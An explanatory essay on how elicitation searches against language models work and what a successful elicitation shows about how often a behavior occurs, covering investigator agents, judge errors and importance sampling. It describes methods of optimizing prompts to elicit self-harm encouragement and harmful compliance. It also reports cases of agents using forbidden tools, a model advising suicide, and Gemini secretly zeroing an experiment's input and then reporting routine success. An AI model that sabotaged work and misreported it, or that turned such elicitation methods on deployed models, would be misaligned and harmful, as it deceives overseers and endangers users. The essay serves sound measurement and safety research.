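# What successful behavior elicitation shows about a language model's propensities

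## What do "elicitation" and "propensity" mean?

Behavior elicitation is the search for inputs that make a language model produce a specified behavior, usually one its developer tried to train out of it. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and generates more text in response. An agent is a language model with access to software tools, so its output can also delete a file or send an email. Developers use elicitation before they release a model to try to find failures before customers do, and outside researchers use it on models already in use.

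A successful search produces a transcript in which the model, for example, encourages self-harm or takes an action that its instructions forbid. The transcript shows that the behavior can happen. It is harder to tell whether the transcript is also evidence of how often the behavior happens among ordinary users, partly because researchers use the same few words for different quantities.

### How an elicitation run works

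Every run starts with a description of the target behavior. *BLOOM-WILT*, an automated testing pipeline, uses one-line descriptions; the one for self-harm encouragement covers any model that encourages self-harm or suicide instead of offering help. A second language model, the investigator, then writes a prompt that might elicit the behavior from the target model being studied. In one *BLOOM-WILT* scenario, it writes as a user whose ten-year relationship has just ended and who wonders whether letting go would be more peaceful than carrying on. The target model answers, and a judge, usually another language model with a scoring guide, reads the exchange and rates how strongly the answer shows the target behavior. The investigator uses that rating to write the next prompt, and the loop continues until the behavior appears or the budget runs out.

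A test becomes a search when its scores guide later attempts. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that mostly lacks this feedback. The tool generates a batch of scenarios from a behavior description, plays each one out with a simulated user, and scores the transcripts. The simulated user reacts to what the target model has just written, but a low score on one scenario isn't used to improve the next. *BLOOM-WILT* adds feedback by having the investigator make several attempts at each scenario and showing it some of its earlier attempts with their scores. On self-harm encouragement by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, this change to the inputs raised the average score to 66% of the maximum, from 51% for a version of Bloom that used the same computing power on independent attempts and kept the best.

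Researchers can also use the score to train the investigator. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) collected ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, then trained an investigator to predict the prompt from the response. Next, they had it write candidate prompts for the responses they wanted and trained it to favor the candidates that made those responses more likely. The investigator had success rates above 80% on several sets of behaviors, but it tended to settle on a single strategy of writing "repeat after me" followed by the wanted text. Li and colleagues avoided this by training again with a penalty for prompts similar to those found in earlier rounds.

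Getting a model to repeat a sentence on request reveals very little about the model, so the value of an elicitation result depends heavily on how the judge scores it. The judge in *BLOOM-WILT* is instructed to give a lower score when the investigator directly tells the target model to misbehave. Bloom's judge rates transcripts from 1 to 10, and Gupta and colleagues count 7 or more as a success in their published results. They also checked eleven candidate judges against human labels on 40 transcripts. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and agreement was strongest at the two ends of the scale. "The model showed the behavior" therefore means that the judge's score met a chosen threshold, with some error near that threshold.

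The word "elicitation" has another use in AI testing that is easy to confuse with this one. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a literature review, describes elicitation largely as the effort to get a model to display its maximum abilities, for instance by giving it better tools or by generating many answers and keeping the best. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out how developers of the most advanced models can assess their risks, defines "model elicitation" as technical work to "systematically enhance" capabilities, propensities and effects so that evaluators can measure their full range. This definition covers both uses. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon is looking for the limit of its abilities, while an investigator hunting for self-harm encouragement is looking for a prompt that produces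 it. Both procedures push the model toward an extreme, so it takes further work to infer its typical behavior from the results.

### From one prompt to a frequency

Most deployed language models generate responses by random sampling. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, the software draws one, and the process repeats, so the same prompt can produce a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a prompt x, written p(x), as the chance that one sampled response to x shows the target behavior. The direct way to estimate p(x) is to send the prompt many times and count the responses that show the behavior. If 3 out of 200 do, the estimate is 1.5%.

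A single attempt can miss behavior that a model rarely produces. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%. This held even for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. A jailbreak that the target model refuses nearly every time may still produce usable instructions if someone keeps trying it.

An elicitation probability belongs to one prompt. Anyone who wants to say how often a model shows a behavior also has to say on which prompts, and how much each of them counts. A reference distribution D supplies that. It could be all the requests that a chatbot received last month, with common requests counting for more than rare ones, or the output of a program that writes test questions. The frequency of the behavior over D is the average of p(x) when x comes from D:

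frequency over D = Σ D(x) · p(x)

where D(x) is the share of prompt x in the distribution and the sum runs over all prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* poses its problem in the same form, as the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property, given a formally specified distribution of inputs. (Jones and colleagues use the name "behavior frequency" for something else, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability lies above a chosen threshold. The difference will matter shortly.)

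Changing D changes the frequency even if the model stays the same. For example, a hypothetical model might encourage self-harm in 20% of its responses to users in acute distress and in 0.1% of its responses to everyone else. On a general-purpose chatbot where 1% of prompts come from distressed users, the frequency is about 0.3%. In a companionship app where 30% of prompts come from distressed users, the same model's frequency is about 6%, or about 20 times as high.

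Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *PropensityBench*. They gave agents a task along with a safe tool and a forbidden one, and counted how often the agents used the forbidden one under pressure such as a deadline. OpenAI's o4-mini used it in 15.8% of cases when its name was alarming and 59.3% when its name sounded harmless, even though the tool and the explicit warnings about its consequences were the same. Each figure is a frequency over one set of situations, so neither is the model's "real" rate.

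Bloom's "elicitation rate" is the share of generated test conversations that score above the threshold. Gupta and colleagues tell users to cite the rate only together with its configuration file, because that file sets the behavior description, the examples and the choice of models, all of which shape the scenarios. When they had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned more Democratic. A developer who changes the model that writes the scenarios therefore also changes D, perhaps without noticing.

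### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the usual distinction between a capability, which is what a system can do, and a propensity, which is what it "tends to do". Grey and Segerie give the example of a model that can write malicious code but does so only when directed to. A test of its coding skill would not show whether it writes such code without being directed to.

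Ability and propensity are hard to separate in practice because most behavior depends on both. Grey and Segerie give the example of truthfulness, which requires a model to have the right information and report it honestly. A newer model may score higher on a truthfulness test because it knows more, even if its honesty hasn't changed. Sehwag and colleagues tried to remove the effect of ability. Their agent is told that a safe tool and a forbidden tool can both finish the job, but the safe one keeps returning errors. Picking the forbidden tool takes no special skill, so the choice is better evidence of a propensity than a score on a hard task would be. The EU code uses the term more loosely. Its list of propensities includes discriminatory bias and "lawlessness", but also a lack of reliable performance, which looks at least as much like a limit on ability.

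Beyond the basic sense of what a model "tends to do", papers use "propensity" in different ways. The simplest use treats a propensity as an overall rate. Gupta and colleagues read a lower elicitation rate in Bloom as a lower propensity, and Sehwag and colleagues report a "PropensityScore" for each model. This kind of rate is a frequency, so it also depends on D. Grey and Segerie's wording, behavior that a model shows "by default", fits this use too, but it doesn't specify the default situation.

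*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single rate cannot describe a propensity. It compares a propensity to the fragility of a glass, which concerns how the chance of breaking rises with the force of the blow, rather than the share of glasses that broke last year. For an AI system, the counterpart of force is incentive, such as whether the prompt presents a harmful act as justified or whether there are signs of monitoring. On this conditional reading, measuring a propensity means deliberately varying such features and recording how the probability of the behavior changes. A successful elicitation gives one point on the resulting curve, probably near an extreme. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that elicitation does not measure propensities at all, because it cannot distinguish what a model does only under contrived provocation from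 what it would do reliably across the circumstances that matter.

Other researchers use "propensity" to mean a stable trait that underlies behavior, much like introversion in psychology. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that an aggregate rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. They propose using a model's pattern of answers to infer its position on a scale such as risk aversion. The test of this estimate is whether it predicts behavior on tasks not used to produce it. The trait definition overlaps with the conditional one (Voudouris and colleagues also call dispositions stable and intrinsic), but it adds the assumption that a single position on a scale can represent a whole curve of responses.

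The interpretation of the o4-mini result depends on which definition of propensity is used. If a propensity is a rate, both measurements are correct, each for its own distribution. On the conditional view, the model has one propensity, and the experiment shows that part of it is a strong sensitivity to labels. The result is harder to explain if a propensity is a trait, since changing a name moved the rate by more than forty points. The rate is the easiest of the three to define, and developers need it to say how many users will be affected.

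### Two ways for a behavior to be rare

Two models can show a behavior equally often on average but differ in how likely each prompt is to elicit it. Suppose that, over a large reference distribution, model A always shows the behavior on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, while model B has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 on every prompt. Both average 0.0001. A service that handled a million such prompts a day would see about 100 cases a day with either model, and nobody could tell from the daily count alone which model was running.

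A search over prompts would distinguish A from B. Once an investigator finds one of A's bad prompts, anyone can reproduce the result, and ten reruns would produce the behavior ten times. With B, no prompt is better than any other, so a success is luck and doesn't help the investigator choose what to try next. If the investigator reran a prompt that had succeeded once, the chance of seeing the behavior again in ten tries would be about 1 in 1,000, so a careless tester might dismiss the one success as a glitch.

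Repeated sampling reverses the result. If a tester draws 30,000 responses to any one prompt, Model B should show the behavior about three times, with a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Model A will never show it, however many responses the tester draws, unless the prompt happens to be one of its bad ones.

Behavior frequency, a threshold measure from Jones and colleagues, also separates the models. If a prompt counts only when its elicitation probability is above one half, A scores 0.0001 and B scores zero. B's zero should not reassure its developer, since tiny probabilities compound over many prompts, as Jones and colleagues note. They define aggregate risk as the chance of at least one occurrence when each of n prompts gets a single response. Over 10,000 prompts drawn at random, that chance is about 63% for both A and B.

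Real models presumably mix the two patterns, and the software settings affect the mix. If the software always takes the most probable next word instead of drawing at random, each prompt has one fixed response and p(x) can only be 0 or 1. A behavior can then be rare only in A's way, because few prompts produce it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* studies small models in this setting. Under ordinary random sampling, behaviors can also be rare in B's way. Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that current safety evaluations concentrate on which inputs lead to harmful outputs and disregard the rare outputs that a given input can produce.

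Model A's bad prompts make up 1 in 10,000 of the distribution only because the example was set up that way. An investigator who finds such a prompt in a real model learns that p(x) is high there, but learns nothing about D(x), the share of real use that the prompt represents, which may be tiny. In its work on a method called abstractive red-teaming, Anthropic observes that automated prompt optimization tends to find highly specific adversarial queries, which real users are unlikely to type in that form; its own method searches for whole categories of queries instead. A prompt on which the model always fails, but which makes up one request in a trillion, adds only one in a trillion to the frequency of failure. The frequency could still be higher if the model also fails on many related, more common prompts. Since the frequency depends on D(x) as well as p(x), it remains an open question whether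 we can infer anything about it from finding prompts with high p(x).

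## What does one successful elicitation prove?

One successful elicitation is enough to refute the claim that a model never does something. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) catalog over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior that they elicited from six open models. In one transcript, a man tells Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the six, that his medical bills are draining his parents' savings and asks how he can help his family. The model advises him to end his life. The claim that this model never encourages suicide would be false even if the model had pointed users to a crisis line in a thousand other transcripts.

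One successful elicitation shows that the behavior is possible, but not how often it occurs. The result applies only to the system the researchers tested. If a company sells the same model behind a filter that blocks such replies, the result disproves the claim that the model never behaves this way, but not the same claim about the product.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies how strongly one success shows that a model can produce an output. Either the model can produce the output under some procedure, or it can't under any. If it can't, an apparent success must be a mistake, for instance by the judge. The chance of such a mistake is ε. A reproduced success is then 1/ε times as likely if the model can produce the output as if it can't. If ε is 1 in 100, the success makes the odds that the model can produce the output 100 times higher.

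One successful elicitation leaves much unresolved. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a blog post by the British government's AI Security Institute about its own experiments, describes two common criticisms of this kind of research. One is that researchers find the behavior by deliberately searching for it, so its prevalence "in the wild" remains unclear. The other is that the behavior may have a harmless explanation, such as conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding.

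Both criticisms apply to a recent example from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was placed in a fictional AI laboratory as a research agent that had objected to an experiment. In one run, the agent replaced a key input with zeros, let the experiment go ahead and reported a routine success. It secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, so the behavior clearly recurs in that scenario. Lynch and colleagues add that its relevance to real risk depends on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise in use, and whether the model would act the same way outside a test.

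### The smallest frequency that a success guarantees

A success does set a minimum for the frequency. The frequency is a sum of terms D(x) · p(x), none of them negative, so the single term for the prompt that the investigator found can never exceed the total:

frequency over D ≥ D(x) · p(x)

Without further assumptions, a single success shows only that the behavior's overall frequency is at least the prompt's share of requests multiplied by the rate at which the prompt elicits the behavior. This lower bound is usually tiny. Suppose a prompt makes up one request in a trillion (10⁻¹²) and elicits the behavior 40% of the time. The behavior then occurs in at least 4 × 10⁻¹³ of requests. Jones and colleagues say deployed models receive billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, the bound implies an average of at least one occurrence every 2,500 days, or about seven years.

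The chance of any specific long message is usually less than one in a trillion. If a reader could correctly guess each next word of a 40-word message one time in ten, the chance of that exact message would be about 10⁻⁴⁰.

The bounds for different prompts add up, but a thousand prompts like the one above would still guarantee only two events every five days. A whole category of prompts can give a much higher bound. Suppose a category makes up 1 in 100,000 requests (10⁻⁵) and the model shows the behavior in 2% of its responses to them. The frequency is then at least 2 × 10⁻⁷, or 200 events a day at the same traffic. This bound is higher, even though the elicitation probability is a twentieth of the single prompt's, because the category's share of real use is ten million times as large.

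The 2% has to be an average over the prompts users write in that category, and an investigator's most successful examples can't provide it. Chowdhury and colleagues group similar prompts into patterns and resample the responses to estimate a rate for each pattern. Some behaviors appear in 1% of responses and others nearly every time. These rates help estimate the p(x) part of the bound, but the other part, the pattern's share of what people ask, requires data about users.

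D(x) is by far the more uncertain of the two numbers. With 11 secret interventions in 20 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 74%. The upper end is about twice the lower, and more runs would narrow the interval. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how often a real laboratory will overrule an agent's objections, restrict its posting rights and leave it with access to the training files, and a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

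### Does a success make a high frequency more likely?

The bound is a minimum, and the true frequency could be far higher. Whether a success makes a high frequency more probable depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the success if the behavior is common divided by its chance if the behavior is vanishingly rare. By Bayes' rule, the developer's updated odds that the behavior is common rather than vanishingly rare equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio.

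A strong search can succeed even when a behavior is extremely rare, because it needs to find only one prompt that works. Its success may therefore be very weak evidence that the behavior is common. Suppose that the search succeeds 95% of the time when the behavior is common and 90% of the time when it is extremely rare. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a developer who started with a 10% probability that the behavior was common should raise it to only about 10.5% after a success.

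Kaur makes this argument about red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. If a procedure succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its results can't help anyone tell them apart, however high its success rate. Kaur mainly discusses failed searches, but the same arithmetic applies to successes. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and an 85% chance against a safe one, which again gives a ratio of 1.06. If the chance against a safe model were 10%, the ratio would be 9, and a success would raise the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 50%. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report gives only the 90% figure.

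The second figure is harder to obtain. Kaur suggests measuring the first on a reference model known to have the problem. To measure the second, testers would need to run the same search on models in which they already knew the behavior to be rare.

Now suppose the developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from ordinary use instead of searching, samples one response to each, and finds exactly one response that shows the behavior. Let "common" mean 1 response in 1,000 and "vanishingly rare" mean 1 in a billion. The chance of exactly one hit is about 37% if the behavior is common and one in a million if it is vanishingly rare. The likelihood ratio is about 370,000, which raises a 10% prior that the behavior is common to above 99.99%. The developer also gets a rough estimate of the frequency, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The difference in evidence comes from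 how the developer found the transcript, which could be word for word the same as one from a long search.

Many searches fall between these extremes, and for them the amount of effort helps indicate how common the behavior is. If the investigator writes no prompt more than 100 times as often as users send it, its expected success rate can be at most 100 times the behavior's frequency in ordinary use. A true success rate of 5% per attempt would then imply a frequency of at least 0.05%. For a heavily optimized investigator, the multiplier is so large that the implied minimum falls almost to zero. Success on the third attempt with a prompt taken nearly unchanged from user logs is therefore evidence that the behavior is not very rare, but success after 10,000 rounds of optimization is not.

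How a prompt looks is a poor guide to how much effort it took to find. In another *WeirdChat* transcript, a user asks in English for an analysis of a moral dilemma about an overcrowded lifeboat, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers in Russian. A philosophy student might ask the same question. But Chowdhury and colleagues either evolved their prompts toward a behavior or generated and tested a large number of them, and they kept the ones that worked. Even an ordinary-looking prompt selected this way is not a random sample from ordinary use.

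Jones and colleagues warn that an optimizer may turn up failures "too rare to ever come up in practice". They prefer to forecast rare behavior from prompts they sample without optimizing.

### What a 100% success rate measures

Some searches almost always succeed. Li and colleagues trained an investigator to start from a response and find a prompt that produces it. They report 100% success on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and an 85% hallucination rate. The target model in both experiments was Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

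For the first result, Li and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench. The investigator wrote 25 candidate prompts for each request, and the software kept the one that made the wanted response most likely. A judge based on GPT-4 then decided whether the target model had complied. The 100% success rate therefore means the search found a working prompt for each of the 50 requests. To measure how often the model complies in ordinary use, they would have had to sample prompts in the proportions users send them and count the compliant responses. The result is also an extreme case of the likelihood argument, because if a search succeeds on every behavior, its successes can't show which behaviors are common and which are rare.

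Li and colleagues tested 3,600 pairs of questions and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Their "85% hallucination rate" is the share of pairs for which the investigator got the target model to support the wrong answer at least once in 25 attempts. This figure is even easier to misread, because it sounds like the share of the model's answers that were false. If all the pairs were equally difficult, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce 85% after 25 attempts. Pooling 75 attempts raised the figure to 93%, with no change to the target model.

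Some of these successes are also very different from what most people would call a hallucination. One wrong answer in the set is that a vampire's bite turns its victim into a vampire. The investigator wrote as someone who had just been bitten and could feel the change beginning. The target model continued the fiction, describing an enzyme in the vampire's saliva that alters DNA. This counts as a success, although a user who wrote that message would presumably want a story.

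Changing the investigator changes the result as well. With only the first stage of its training, the investigator succeeded on 42% of the AdvBench requests. Li and colleagues also tried prompts developed against Llama on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the prompts worked for 26% of the requests. Their usual training data came from real conversations, which may include jailbreaks that people had written. When they trained the investigator on synthetic conversations instead, the figure for the same Claude model fell to 0%.

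Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate estimates a probability, and that this probability has no definite meaning until researchers specify the attacker's goals and resources, what counts as success, and how they combine repeated attempts. Comparing a one-attempt rate with a best-of-25 rate is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds other sources of variation, including who is on the red team and what instructions they receive.

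### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

Even an existence proof requires that the behavior really occurred, and a long search makes that harder to establish. Suppose an investigator makes 10,000 attempts and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses. The judge will produce about 10 false positives. If the search also finds one genuine case, about 10 of the 11 flagged transcripts will be mistakes. The same judge would look excellent on an ordinary test set in which half the responses were harmful.

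In Kaur's ratio of 1/ε, ε is the chance that a whole adaptive campaign produces at least one false hit. Kaur treats the campaign as one trial because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. If the judge's error rate is 1 in 1,000, that chance is above 99.99% over 10,000 attempts, so an unchecked hit is almost no evidence that the model can show the behavior at all. Using the judge's error rate itself as ε would wrongly imply that the hit multiplies the odds by 1,000.

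False flags also weaken the evidence from random sampling. In the earlier example with 1,000 ordinary prompts, a judge with this error rate would raise about one false flag if the behavior were vanishingly rare, and about two flags, one of them true, if it were common. Exactly one flag is therefore slightly more likely if the behavior is vanishingly rare. The likelihood ratio of 370,000 holds only if someone has confirmed that the hit is real.

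Optimization can make the judge's errors more frequent, because an investigator that learns from the judge's scores will learn to produce whatever raises them. Li and colleagues found that their investigators sometimes exploited the judges. Chowdhury and colleagues had the same problem with an early judge for self-harm, which counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation, so a search using that judge could return many harmless first-aid tips.

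*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how often an automatic judge can mistake harmless responses for harmful ones. Its data come from five kinds of attack on four open models, with up to 10,000 attempts per request for the most sampling-intensive attack. An automatic judge picked out the responses it considered harmful, and people then labeled 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, they rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The percentages printed beside these counts are swapped, but the paper also reports that samples become scarcer as the harm rating rises, which fits the counts.) Four other safety judges did little better than chance at separating the two groups.

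The test included only responses that one judge had already labeled as successes, rightly or wrongly, which excluded the easy refusals, so the result does not show that these judges are useless in general. But these are the responses a researcher has after a successful search. Correcting for false positives can also change which attack seems strongest. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

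The first remedy is to stop the search and sample new responses to the same prompts. If the judge's errors are random, then across 100 new responses per prompt, each of the 11 flagged prompts that was flagged by mistake will get about 0.1 flags on average. A prompt that elicits the behavior 40% of the time will get about 40. This sample is still too small to distinguish a prompt that works only 1 time in 1,000 from one that was flagged by mistake.

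New responses also correct a bias in the estimate of p(x). If 1,000 prompts each elicit the behavior 10% of the time and an investigator tries each one three times, then on average one prompt will succeed on all three attempts and appear to have an elicitation probability of 100%. New responses to that prompt will show the behavior only about 10% of the time. The estimate of p(x) in the bound D(x) · p(x) should use only these new responses, because the investigator chose the prompt based on the first three.

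Some errors will persist through any amount of resampling. If the judge classifies ice on the skin as self-harm, it will do so again for the next 100 responses. A second judge can catch such errors. If its mistakes were independent of the first judge's and equally rare, the expected number of false hits would fall from 10 to 0.01. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges often share their mistakes. On some behaviors they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When all the other judges misjudged a response, the remaining one usually did too.

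A human reader is therefore the better second judge, at least for a sample of the hits. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review transcripts from the search and label whether each one showed the behavior. Where the judge's labels differed from theirs, a language model revised the scoring guide. The researchers repeated this until the labels matched consistently, and only then estimated each behavior's rate by resampling. Retesting the prompt and having a person confirm the hit can make ε small enough that the success can again serve as an existence proof.

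### When possibility is enough

Sometimes a developer should act on one successful elicitation alone, without knowing how often the behavior occurs. But the developer needs a reason beyond the behavior being possible. Searches succeed so often, as in Li and colleagues' 50 successes out of 50, that nearly any model would fail if possibility were enough.

One such reason is that hostile users also search for prompts that work. A prompt's share of last month's requests is a poor guide to its share next month if someone posts it on a forum. The prompt that made up one request in a trillion worked 40% of the time. If 1,000 people a day copy it into a service with a billion daily queries, its share rises to one in a million, and the guaranteed minimum rises from one event in seven years to 400 a day. A determined attacker can also retry an unreliable prompt. If it elicits the behavior 1% of the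 time, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

When the threat is a deliberate attacker, a search's success rate is close to the right measurement. Li and colleagues' 100% success rate is a poor estimate of what ordinary users will see, but a reasonable one of what an attacker with a similar investigator could get from Llama-3.1 8B. The time and hardware the search requires also matter, since an attack that takes an afternoon will attract more people than one that needs a cluster of specialized chips. Attackers also need the output to work. The labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted malicious code as harmful if it was an attempt to comply, even if it wouldn't run. A success by that standard proves that the model's refusals can fail, but not that the model can provide useful help.

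Even a very low frequency can also be unacceptable if the stakes are high enough. Jones and colleagues note that for some risks a single failure can be catastrophic. One rude reply in seven years would be a minor defect, but one set of working instructions for a biological weapon would not. Under Kaur's decision rule, if releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100.

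An existence proof can push a developer past that limit even though it provides almost no evidence about frequency. Suppose the developer thought there was a 0.1% chance that the model could produce the instructions at all, and would treat any such ability as unsafe. A carefully checked success with an ε of 1 in 100 raises that probability to about 9%, well above the limit. A developer who already knew the model had the ability would learn much less from the same transcript, and would need to know how easily people could elicit it.

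Finally, a safety argument may depend on the claim that a model never does something. For example, a laboratory might let an agent run experiments without independent checks, on the grounds that the agent will refuse openly if it objects. Lynch and colleagues' transcript of Gemini's sabotage removes the support for that argument as applied to Gemini, whether the true rate in real laboratories is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. Without knowing the rate, the laboratory could justify adding a check that compares the files used in each run with the approved ones, which would have caught the zeros. If it would rather keep the agent unchecked, it has to replace "never" with a rate it is willing to accept and show that the agent stays below it.

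## How can a very small chance of the behavior on one prompt be measured?

A laboratory has to measure rates close to zero to show that its model stays below some failure rate. The simplest case is the elicitation probability p(x) of a fixed prompt x, which we shorten to p.

### Counting responses

The direct method is to count the hits among n responses, which statisticians call Monte Carlo estimation. The count varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of about √(np) when p is small. Dividing that by the expected count, np, gives the typical error as a fraction of the true value:

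relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

The precision of an estimate depends on the number of hits, meaning responses that show the behavior, and an error of 10% takes about 100 of them. If p, the probability of the behavior, is 10⁻⁴, getting 100 hits takes about a million responses. Yang, Mittal and colleagues calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) that a behavior with a probability of one in a billion takes about 10¹¹. A small sample usually gives an estimate of zero. If p is 10⁻⁴, a tester who draws 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of getting no hits.

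Angell and colleagues tested how much small samples miss by sending each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and used plain wording with no jailbreak. An automatic judge scored every response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they took one response per request with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word.

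| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On most of these requests, Llama-3.1-8B has a small chance of complying, which a test with one response per request would almost never reveal. The ranking of the models also changed with more responses, as Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more once the number of responses per request passed about 1,000.

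False flags could inflate the last column, since one among 10,000 responses is enough to count a request as a failure. The result for Olmo suggests that they explain only a small part of it. Even if all of Olmo's flags were false and spread evenly across requests, the judge would be wrongly flagging only about 2 in 100,000 responses. At that rate, about 18% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B would have a false flag, far short of the 74% counted as failures. This assumes the judge is no less accurate on Llama's responses.

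### Sampling from a less safe model

The experiment took more than three million responses per model. Importance sampling requires fewer because it draws responses from a different model that shows the behavior often, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

Let P(y) be the chance that the target model gives response y to the prompt, and let h(y) be 1 if y shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The elicitation probability is the total chance of all the bad responses:

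p = Σ P(y) · h(y)

Now take a second distribution over responses, Q, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the proposal Q, so a researcher can estimate it by drawing n responses from Q, giving each bad one the weight P(y)/Q(y) and each harmless one zero, and taking the mean. If Q produces a particular bad response 1,000 times as often as the target model does, that response gets a weight of 1/1,000 each time it appears. Anyone who can see both models' next-word probabilities can easily compute P(y) and Q(y), because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

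Suppose that only two possible responses to a prompt show the behavior. The target model gives the first with probability 10⁻⁶ and the second with probability 10⁻⁴, so p is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. The proposal gives each of them half the time and never gives anything else. The first response then has a weight of 10⁻⁶ ÷ ½, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the second has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The average weight is

½ · (2 × 10⁻⁶) + ½ · (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

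which is the true value. About 100 draws from this proposal bring the relative error down to 10%. Plain sampling would need about a million.

### How a proposal can mislead

The average is right only if the proposal can produce every bad response that the target model can produce. Statisticians call this a shared-support condition. Angell and colleagues state it for every response the target model might give, while Yang and colleagues state it only for responses that show the behavior. The narrower version is enough, so the proposal in the example could leave out all the harmless responses.

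The proposal must be able to produce every response that shows the behavior. Suppose it always gave the first response and never the second. Every draw would have a weight of 10⁻⁶, so the researcher would report a p of 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times too low. Every run would give the same estimate, so nothing in the data would suggest a problem.

A proposal can satisfy the condition and still give an estimate that is almost as bad. Suppose it gives the first response 99.9% of the time and the second 0.1%. The second response has a weight of 0.1, and the average is still correct over a very long run. But in 500 draws there is a 61% chance that the second response never appears, and the estimate is again about 10⁻⁶. If it appears once, the estimate is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the true value. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 98,000 draws, a thousand times as many as with the even split.

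Yang and colleagues separate these problems in a formula for the squared relative error:

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the chance that a response drawn from the proposal shows the behavior. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the proposal's mix of bad responses differs from the target model's. Making a model less safe raises r, which shrinks the first term, but it may also make the model misbehave in ways the target model rarely would, which raises the second term. In the lopsided example r is 1, so all of the error comes from the difference in mix.

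The best possible proposal would give only bad responses, in the same proportions as the target model does. In the example, it would give the first about 1% of the time and the second about 99%. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But calculating this proposal's probabilities requires knowing p in advance.

Long responses make the weights harder to control, because each weight is a product with one factor per word. If the target model is 5% more likely than the proposal to produce each word of a 200-word response, its weight is about 17,000.

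Researchers often check a proposal by seeing whether the observed weights are similar in size. With the lopsided proposal, this check would give its best result in the 61% of runs where the answer is 100 times too low, because all the weights in those runs are identical. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that observed weights can't prove that a proposal covers unseen responses.

### How well it works on real models

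To build their proposals, Angell and colleagues altered each target model's internal activity so that it refused less often. They then blended the altered model with the original, so that the proposal could produce any response the target could. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. The most heavily altered version was not the best choice because its harmful responses were less like the target model's.

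Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per request generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. Further tests covered sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and hallucination, with 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest where the behavior was rarest.

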